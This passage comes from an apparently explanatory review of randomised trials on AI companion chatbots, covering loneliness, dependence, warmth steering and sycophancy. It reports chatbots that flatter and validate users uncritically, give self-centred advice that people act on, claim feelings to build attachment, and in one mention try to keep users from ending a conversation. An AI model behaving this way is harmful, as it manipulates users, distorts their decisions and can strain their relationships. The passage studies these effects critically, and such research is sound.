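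de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 online participants. When they merely said what they expected, the gap between the two hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than normal, it averaged 0.6. They consider the weaker hint more informative than the clues in a typical study, and conclude that demand effects are usually modest.

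### Does this reassurance apply to feelings?

Political scientists have found even less bias. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people and randomly told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. Telling them did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently produce a demand effect.

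One possible reason, discussed in the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), is that people on survey sites don't read carefully and can't act on a hint they skim past. If so, the finding is less reassuring for chatbot experiments, where participants spend 15 minutes in conversation and researchers exclude those who fail attention checks.

The tasks also differ. A participant who wants to help a researcher studying racial bias in hiring has to work out which answer would support the hypothesis, whereas Owen only has to report feeling better after someone was nice to him. Among the economic tasks, the gap with the weaker hint was close to zero when people did a tedious job without performance pay, but 0.29 standard deviations when they decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them. Answering a loneliness question after a friendly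 chat may be more like returning a favour than doing a tedious job, though nobody can infer the size of the bias from this resemblance.

Loneliness scores in the three-chatbot experiment had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so by a rough calculation, a bias of 0.13 standard deviations would be just under 4 points and a bias of 0.6 would be about 17. Jessie's advantage over the limited chatbot was 9.2 points. The smaller bias would explain less than half of that advantage, but the larger one would be more than enough to explain all of it. Even the smaller bias could explain all of the formal assistant's 2.6-point advantage.

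Jessie probably made people feel less lonely for a while. The effect appeared in several experiments, including the one without earlier questions, and people in the first experiment reported more relief than they had predicted. The size of the effect is much less certain. Researchers could estimate it more precisely by repeating the three-chatbot experiment with the two kinds of hint, which would take one more afternoon of online recruitment.

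### Why dependence needs more than one session

A single session suits outcomes that can change within minutes, such as mood, and lets researchers test which feature of a chatbot changes them. Researchers can also measure people's immediate reactions to sycophancy, a persuasive argument or a chatbot's attempt to stop them from ending the conversation.

Emotional dependence takes longer to develop than a single session allows. Someone who met a chatbot fifteen minutes ago cannot have come to need it. They may say they want to talk to it again, but people also say this about things they enjoy without depending on them. To measure dependence, researchers have to see whether people keep returning to the chatbot when upset, whether they give up other ways of coping, and what happens when it is unavailable.

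Researchers also cannot work out the long-term effect by adding up short-term ones. The first 15 minutes could look the same whether a chatbot later supports someone's friendships or replaces them. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that in a two-week trial with 296 students, negative moods eased right after the chatbot conversations. But by the end, the chatbot was no better for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

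## Trials that compare a chatbot with another activity

In that two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), researchers randomly assigned first-semester students, who had not sought out a companion, to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, write a sentence a day in a journal, or text another first-year student they didn't know. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

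In trials like this one, the effect of Sam has no single value, because the comparison activity is part of the quantity being estimated. The main finding would have been that chatbots do nothing for loneliness if the trial had compared Sam only with the journal, or that people are better company than machines if it had compared Sam only with the fellow student.

The activities also differed in ways other than who was texting. The student pairs met briefly in person before they began, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A fellow student can also become a friend, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

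Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' did, but students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests in UBC Psychology's account that people may need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of giving support from the effects of meeting in person or the prospect of a real friendship. A university can decide what to offer new students without knowing which of these mattered, but the distinction is important for anyone who wants to conclude that AI can't relieve loneliness.

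### Choosing the comparison

The weakest design has no comparison group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled ten studies of older people and found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations from start to end.

Much of a drop in loneliness during a trial can happen without any chatbot. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American students a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and only slightly faster among students with the app (β = −0.03). Without the waiting-list group, researchers could have credited Flourish with the whole decline.

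Comparing an app with a waiting list doesn't show what caused the extra improvement. The researchers accept that demand effects may explain some of their results. Flourish's chatbot also encouraged students to do things such as compliment someone, so the benefit may have come from doing these things. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it.

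Another option is to let the comparison group keep using AI as usual. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study that 149 people completed. They asked 89 of them to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. Scores for withdrawal, meaning discomfort without AI, rose by 18% in this group and by 16% in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the 18% rise, which was statistically significant, would look like growing dependence.

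Attachment did rise more among the people assigned to emotional conversations, by 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). One of them "cried saying goodbye" to ChatGPT at the end. The percentages exaggerate the change, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached.

| Comparison | What the chatbot's advantage or disadvantage would reflect |
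|---|---|
| Waiting list | The conversations, but also expectations, routine and having something to do |
| AI as usual | Extra emotional use, on top of whatever people already do |
| One-sentence journal | The conversations and the time they take, but not the daily habit of reporting |
| Word games | Conversation rather than another enjoyable way to pass ten minutes |
| Texting a stranger | Everything that differs between a chatbot and a person |

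Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found no clear difference between how well mental-health chatbots did against a waiting list (a passive control) and against another activity (an active control). One would expect a larger benefit against a waiting list, but in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, depressive symptoms fell by 0.60 standard deviations relative to active controls and by 0.49 relative to passive ones. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, the benefit was 0.20 larger against passive controls, but the standard error was 0.25.

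This is some evidence that the choice of control group matters less than critics of waiting lists assume, at least for depression. The evidence is not strong, because the trials also differed in their chatbots and patients. "Active control" is also a broad label that would cover both a one-sentence journal and a human texting partner, which led to very different results in the UBC trial.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

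Word games are a stricter comparison than a one-sentence journal because they take as long as the chats and people enjoy them. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play New York Times games such as Wordle. They asked both groups to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and in each group, those who completed the study chatted or played 6.6 days a week.

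The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in *social health*, an 18-item measure of how people feel about their friendships, their place in the community and their ability to cope. They also gave similar ratings of how much the activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

The one difference was in how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After the first week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but agreeing that "I want or need company right now" could equally mean that someone feels a lack of company. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on five measures at three or four dates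 each. With 18 comparisons in all, about one would be expected to be significant even if there were no real effect.

The researchers argue that the averages hide a more important pattern related to how human-like people found Replika. Participants who wanted company more on the first day were more inclined to think Replika had feelings, consciousness and other human qualities (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human-like also reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52). The researchers write in the abstract that this "may be cause for concern". Yet the more human-like people found Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships (0.71 by the final survey).

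Random assignment doesn't support this part of the argument, because people weren't assigned to see Replika as human-like. People who enjoyed the chats may have given generous answers to both sets of questions. That would explain why seeing Replika as human-like had no significant correlation with social health, which people rated without reference to the chatbot. It would also explain why word-game players who attributed human qualities to the games reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33), although those perceived qualities are unlikely to have caused the effects. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to assign people to more and less human-like chatbots.

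Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether the activities became habits. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Among them, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial ended, and 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Some stopped within days, and at four weeks 40% of the word-game players and 9% of the Replika users were still continuing.

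The word games were more habit-forming, as reported, but this is weaker evidence about dependence than it seems. Wordle is a demanding comparison because it is one of the most successful daily habits on the internet, and a person can play it every morning without needing it to manage their feelings. The Replika users also had not chosen Replika. Among the 1,182 Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, who had chosen theirs, at least 331 (28%) were still using chatbots about a year later, counting everyone who missed the follow-up as having quit.

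### What "no significant difference" rules out

A trial can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the trial is too small. *Power* is the probability that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

With n people in each group, the standard error of a standardised effect is roughly √(2/n). For 90 people per group, that is 0.149. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.29. But a true effect of exactly 0.29 would be significant only about half the time, because chance would push the result below the threshold as often as above it. To be significant 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

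smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/90) ≈ 0.42.

Guingrich and Graziano began with about 90 people per group but analysed only those who completed the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. The smaller groups raise the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect to about 0.45 standard deviations. On the eight-question loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, an effect of that size would mean answering about three of the questions one step higher. Few people would expect ten minutes a day with Replika to change loneliness that much in three weeks.

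Real effects may be much smaller. In a trial with existing users, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 90 people per group and a single final measurement would have only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect that small. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same number of participants by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start. If loneliness scores before and after a trial correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the smallest detectable effect by 40%, from 0.45 to 0.27 in a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's. They instead compared the groups' scores separately at each date.

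Power is mainly useful for planning a trial. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Guingrich and Graziano give no effect sizes or intervals for their null results, but the group sizes limit how reassuring those results can be. Even if the two groups' average loneliness had been identical at the end, the 95% interval would have run from about −0.31 to 0.31.

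Whether that is good enough depends on the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest effect that would change someone's decision. An interval of ±0.31 is narrow enough if a health ministry would act on a 0.5 increase in loneliness, because it rules out an increase that large, but it is too wide if the ministry would act on an increase of 0.2. Researchers should choose this number before they see the data, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one just outside the interval.

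Some null results are too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 95 people in each condition. It estimated that the agents reduced loneliness by 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a large benefit, but the interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23 because the trials' results differed so much. The estimate is not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that chatbots don't help lonely older people.

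### A small trial with a precise answer

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a much narrower interval from only 52 students in Singapore. Each student spent five minutes an evening from Monday to Friday chatting with ChatGPT as a friend in one week and writing a journal in another, in random order. Comparing each student's results from the two weeks removes most of the effect of differences between people.

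Scores for dependency on generative AI averaged 2.66 after the chats and 2.61 after the journal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The interval for the difference ran from −0.08 to 0.18 points. Since students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, this makes an increase of more than about 0.2 standard deviations unlikely. (The reported d of 0.11 is larger than 0.05/0.9 because it divides by the standard deviation of each student's change between the two weeks, which is smaller.)

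The researchers also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Theirs was 0.21, meaning that the data were nearly five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 83% confident that there is no effect. However, "an effect" here means the software's default range of effects, half of which are larger than about 0.7, so the Bayes factor is mainly evidence against a large effect. An effect of 0.1 would have fitted the data slightly better than no effect.

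The only well-being result that reached significance was self-esteem, which was slightly higher after journaling than after chatting (2.72 against 2.63 on a four-point scale, p = 0.045). The abstract refers to "trade-offs for self-esteem", but the Bayes factor was 1.06, so the data were about equally likely with or without a difference. The students also did not answer the self-esteem questions before they started, so it is impossible to tell whether chatting lowered their self-esteem or journaling raised it.

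The trial estimated the effect on dependency fairly precisely, but the result applies narrowly. The students had only twenty-five minutes of conversation, and the questionnaire asked about generative AI in general, which they may depend on for coursework. Roughly half of them also chatted first and kept the journal second. If the chats made them more dependent and this lasted into the following week, it would have raised both their chatbot and journal scores and shrunk the difference between the two.

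### Paid to have a companion

Owen used ChatGPT without being paid, but Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 a week for regular use. They also warned participants that they might have to leave if they used their assigned activity on fewer than four days in a week. This kept people in the trial who would otherwise have deleted Replika after an afternoon. The average therefore includes people whose boredom would ordinarily have protected them from any harm and deprived them of any benefit.

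Assigning people a fixed amount of daily chatbot use removes much of what makes someone dependent. Chatting for ten minutes a day because a researcher asked is more like doing homework than seeking comfort. Participants could chat for longer, but they had no particular reason to.

Participants also had reasons not to confide in the chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, and Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that the researchers could read their conversations. These are reasonable precautions, but confiding in a chatbot is probably one of the main ways people become attached to it.

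Three weeks may also be too short. Kirk and colleagues found that, over four weeks, people enjoyed a relationship-seeking chatbot less while becoming more attached to it. A short trial with people who are new to companions could therefore measure enjoyment when it is near its highest and attachment when it is just beginning, making the product look better than it would after a year. For people who find chatbots awkward at first, a short trial could instead make the product look worse.

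The people most likely to be harmed or helped are often missing from these trials. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, both groups' average desire for company was below 2, the answer labelled "a little". Most of the UBC students were not very lonely either, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, favoured lonely applicants and recruited many people with mental health conditions (57% of those assigned to emotional conversations). Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable with 47 others and found no difference in how much they thought Replika had affected their relationships. With so few people, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

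The reason to run these trials is that only random assignment reliably removes self-selection among new users. Trials that pay existing users to stop can't replace these trials, because their participants had chosen to use a chatbot long before the trial began.

The effect of a companion on people who did not seek one out is the relevant one when a university gives every new student a chatbot like Sam, or a messaging app adds a companion to everyone's contact list. But it is a poor guide to how Character.AI affects the people who spend their evenings there.

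Researchers could run a randomised trial with people more like those who choose to use companions. They could recruit adults who already want to try one, randomly assign them to start now or wait three months, and let the first group use it as much or as little as they like. Some of those told to wait would start anyway, so an intention-to-treat analysis would probably underestimate the effect, and the trial would need more people to compensate.

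## Trials that vary how the chatbot behaves

Students felt less lonely after texting each other than after texting a chatbot, but an engineer can't tell from that result what to change about the chatbot. To find out, researchers can give everyone a chatbot and randomly vary one of its features. The groups then spend their time in much the same way, so the novelty of having a chatbot and people's hopes for it should affect each group about equally.

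Three large trials each varied a different feature of the chatbot. Fang and colleagues varied whether people typed or spoke to it. Kirk and colleagues varied how hard it tried to build a relationship. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how readily it agreed with people.

### Voice, text and a result that disappeared

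Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had people use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, with about 327 people in each mode. They asked some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their own topics.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice lowered emotional dependence compared with text. The abstract of the October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of mode or topic. Both versions cover the same participants, but the first analysis adjusted for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot, and the revision's main analysis does not.

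Adjusting for minutes of use, to compare people who used the chatbot equally, can create an apparent effect where none exists. Minutes are a post-treatment variable, because the mode probably influenced how long people talked. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

Suppose voice has no effect on anyone's dependence. The text and voice groups each have 50 lonely people, who score 3 for dependence, and 50 others, who score 1. In the text group, the lonely people chat for ten minutes a day and the others stop after two. Voice is more fun, so in the voice group 25 of the others also chat for ten minutes.

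| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people chatting for 10 minutes (dependence 3) | 50 | 50 |
| Others chatting for 10 minutes (dependence 1) | 0 | 25 |
| Others chatting for 2 minutes (dependence 1) | 50 | 25 |
| Average dependence of 10-minute users | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Average dependence of everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Voice seems to protect ten-minute users only because it brings 25 less dependent people into that group. A regression that adjusts for minutes would estimate that voice lowers dependence by 0.43 points. It would also estimate that ten-minute users are 1.7 points more dependent than two-minute users, although chatting makes nobody dependent in this example.

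If voice made people talk for longer, and talking for longer made them dependent, the same adjustment would hide that harm, because it compares people who talked for equal minutes. A company that adds a voice mode would get the longer conversations too, so it needs to know how everyone with voice compares with everyone with text, however long they talked.

In the revised analysis, outcomes still tended to be slightly worse with text than with voice, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 327 people per mode, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero would be about ±0.15 standard deviations, or narrower after adjusting for people's starting scores. That is about half as wide as the equivalent interval for the trial comparing Replika with word games. A large effect of voice is therefore unlikely, at least over a month of short chats, but a small one is possible.

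People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly less dependent than those who talked about anything they liked (β = −0.09, p = 0.05), and their problematic use was slightly lower (β = −0.04, p = 0.04). But the trial compared two voices with text, and two kinds of topic with free choice, on four outcomes. That makes 16 tests, and neither difference was significant after Fang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

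The revised abstract gives more prominence to the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. News coverage in March also focused on this result. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent, but that Cathy Mengying Fang was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

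She was right to be wary, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. The abstract's other correlation, between trusting the chatbot and depending on it, has a similar problem, since people may come to trust the chatbot because they already depend on it.

To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise how long people talk to the chatbot, for example by limiting one group to five minutes a day and asking another to talk for half an hour. This would also make the trial more relevant to the public debate, which is about people who talk to companions for far longer than five minutes.

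### How to set a dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues designed their experiment more like a drug trial. They varied the chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal calculations with a *steering vector*. They chose this over the usual method, giving the chatbot written instructions that users don't see, because over a month a participant who finds the chatbot cold may ask it to be friendlier. If it complies, the groups become more alike.

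As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers had AI models write thousands of conversations with two possible replies, one of which sought a relationship with the user while the other avoided it. From about 16,000 such examples, they trained one more list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one layer makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the other reply more likely. During the trial, the calculation at that layer was

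new activations = original activations + λv.

Each participant's chatbot had a dose, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the chatbot was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and alter. Positive doses made it more likely to joke and to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while negative doses made it formal and impersonal.

The method held up well in tests. When simulated users asked a chatbot to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered chatbots shifted by less than 0.25, although the researchers ran this test at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger steering than any used in the trial. Because users could easily change how ordinary Llama behaved, the researchers mainly compare the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two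 cold ones (λ below 0) and leave out the version in the middle. In another test, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily warmer as λ rose, with hardly any loss of coherence.

The vector also increased sycophancy, with test scores rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm chatbots were probably also more agreeable, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be due to agreement.

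### A month of warm and cold chatbots

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who were asked to talk to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

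After every conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People rated the two as about equally helpful throughout.

Separation distress grew over the month instead of fading. Each Friday, people rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster at higher doses. Averaged over the month, they were 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. Based on the reported slopes, the gap between warm and cold would have been a little under 5 points after the first week and a little over 7 after the fourth, so most of the effect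 of warmth was present within a week.

The rise over time is hard to interpret because it came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The statement was about a weekend apart in week two but about never talking to the chatbot again in week four, so someone who was equally attached all month could reasonably give a higher answer at the end. The difference between the warm and cold versions doesn't have this problem, since both groups were about to lose the chatbot.

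The warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100. In the single-session trial, the researchers found no clear effect on this intention a month later. The warm versions also moved people 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from seeing the chatbot as a tool to seeing it as a friend, one of the largest effects in the study.

Memory had much less effect than warmth, and no detectable effect on most measures of appeal and attachment. People clearly noticed whether their chatbot had memory, rating how well it seemed to remember them at 84 with it and 33 without. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm versions thought it had remembered more about them.

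### More warmth is not always more attachment

Drug researchers plot a *dose-response curve*, which relates the size of a dose to the size of its effect. Here the dose was the chatbot's warmth, and engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this drop reflects an "uncanny valley", in which people recoil from a machine that acts too much like a person. A chatbot that claims to have had a difficult childhood, for example, may put people off.

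A company that tones down a gushing chatbot a little to make it safer, from 1 to 0.5, could make users more attached. To reduce attachment, it would have to tone the chatbot down well past the point where attachment peaks, which would probably make the chatbot less appealing.

The researchers also estimated where commercial chatbots lie on this curve. They gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, which is close to the peak. However, this estimate relies on one model's scores for single replies, and newer chatbots may differ. The peak's position is also uncertain because the trial tested only five doses. A λ of 0.5 had a larger effect than 0 or 1, but the true maximum could be at 0.3 or 0.7.

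### No detectable change in health

Before and after the month, people answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

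These null results are much more informative than those of smaller trials, because they rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks. Warm chatbots made people sadder to leave them than cold ones did, but people's health didn't measurably differ. The intervals are for the difference between warm and cold chatbots, so they don't rule out that both kinds helped or harmed people equally.

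The abstract goes further and states that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". The researchers based this on a comparison between the month-long group and the single-session group, but they did not randomise people between the two. People who had discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had discussed their feelings were no different from it.

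In the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations). The researchers interpret this as a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. It might also be an effect of the questionnaire, because people who have spent twenty sessions describing their troubles can probably recall more of them when answering it. Either way, the difference is too small to be a reason to avoid confiding in a chatbot.

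### The "dependency profile"

Averages can hide a vulnerable minority, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed. For each person, they estimated one slope for liking (how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, rated daily) and one for wanting (separation distress, rated weekly), then grouped people by whether each slope was positive or negative. They found that 23.0% of participants had what they call a dependency profile, meaning that these people liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it.

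The method can't show that nearly a quarter of users became dependent, because chance alone could produce a similar share. If everyone's ratings changed at random, about half of the liking slopes and half of the wanting slopes would be positive, and each of the four combinations of rising or falling liking and wanting would contain about 25% of people.

Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28.0% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have the dependency profile. The table gives the actual shares, with the shares expected from unrelated changes in brackets.

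| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% (40.2%) | 23.0% (28.0%) |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% (18.8%) | 18.1% (13.1%) |

Fewer people had the dependency profile than would be expected if changes in liking and wanting were unrelated. The two tended to rise or fall together, so most people who became sadder to leave the chatbot had also come to enjoy it more, which is the usual pattern for things people like.

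The researchers' method of estimating slopes probably increased the number of people counted as wanting the chatbot more over time. Their statistical model moves each person's slope towards the group average, which is sensible when someone has given only four ratings. But the average slope for wanting was positive, so someone who gave the same rating every Friday would get a slightly positive slope and be counted as wanting the chatbot more.

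These flaws affect the warm and cold groups alike, so a difference between the groups can still be evidence. The researchers report one extra case of the dependency profile for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this means roughly 25% of people with warm versions had the profile, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. The p-value was 0.025 in a test for an increase only, and would be about 0.05 in a test for a difference in either direction. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from almost no extra cases to one for every 12 people.

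The contrast was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. The rates were about 27% and 18%, or one extra case for every 11 people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

It may still have little to do with dependence. People initially liked the warm chatbots much more than the cold ones, but the gap narrowed considerably as ratings of the warm chatbots fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Liking would therefore fall for more people in the warm group, and more of them would fit the dependency profile, even if warmth had no effect on how wanting changed over time. For example, a woman's rating of a warm chatbot might fall from 80 to 75 while a man's rating of a cold one rises from 60 to 65. If both become slightly sadder to say goodbye, only she fits the dependency profile, although she still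 likes her chatbot more than he likes his.

The researchers call the 23 a "number needed to harm", a medical term for how many people must take a drug before one more suffers a side effect, such as a stroke. The harm counted here is a pair of slopes, and nobody checked whether people with that pair slept worse, saw their friends less or struggled to stop using the chatbot. The 6-point difference in separation distress is better evidence about warmth than the profiles are, because it doesn't depend on sorting people into types.

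### Why agreement can feel like friendship

The warm chatbots in that trial were probably also more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues, mainly at Oxford and Stanford, varied sycophancy more directly. In five studies with 3,075 people, they compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which supported the user's view, with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both versions had the same instructions on tone and style.

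In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated which kinds of support they would want from either a chatbot or someone close to them. They wanted understanding (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from a person than from a chatbot, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. Those with the sycophantic version felt that it gave them more understanding (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), which people in the first study had mainly wanted from friends and family, but no more useful information.

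In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the chatbots and then predicted how a conversation about the same problem would go with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

Nobody in that study went on to have the conversation, so the results concern people's expectations, which may be wrong. Feeling that you have talked enough is also not obviously bad. A man who has worked out with a chatbot how to word an apology to his brother doesn't need to discuss it with his sister too. It would be worse if he decided not to apologise because the chatbot assured him he was right.

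### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most important because it lasted long enough for participants to see their friends during it. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with chatbots had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each involving something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could be harmful in such situations.

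People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). This is the same gap as if about one person in five had answered one point lower. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people (d = −0.03), but they came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. That difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

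The result on satisfaction calls for caution. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and only one of their four primary outcomes, the preference for advice, changed significantly. The other three were how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves as better than average. If agreement from a chatbot were harming people's friendships, one might expect them to feel less understood by their friends. The estimate was in that direction, but it was small and not significant (d = −0.08).

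Comparison with the group without a chatbot can't establish what happened to satisfaction either, because its members answered only the first and last surveys, whereas the other groups reported on their social lives every week. The gap of 0.19 points could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends, or that the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied, perhaps by getting them to consider the other person's side. A company would want to reduce sycophancy in both cases, but the sycophantic chatbot would be worse than no chatbot only in the first.

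Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop to people comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a mediation analysis, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This is plausible, because a friend who interrupts and disagrees may seem worse after three weeks with a listener who never does. However, the gap is calculated partly from how understood people feel by their friends, which is also a large part of how satisfied they are with those friends. The gap and satisfaction would therefore be correlated even if no one compared friends with chatbots.

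The advice itself might also be responsible. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others, and people in that group were more inclined to act on it. Someone who follows such advice may well get along worse with their friends that week. The researchers tested a related explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with. In an extra study with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, though twelve conversations might.

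### What people choose after three messages

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

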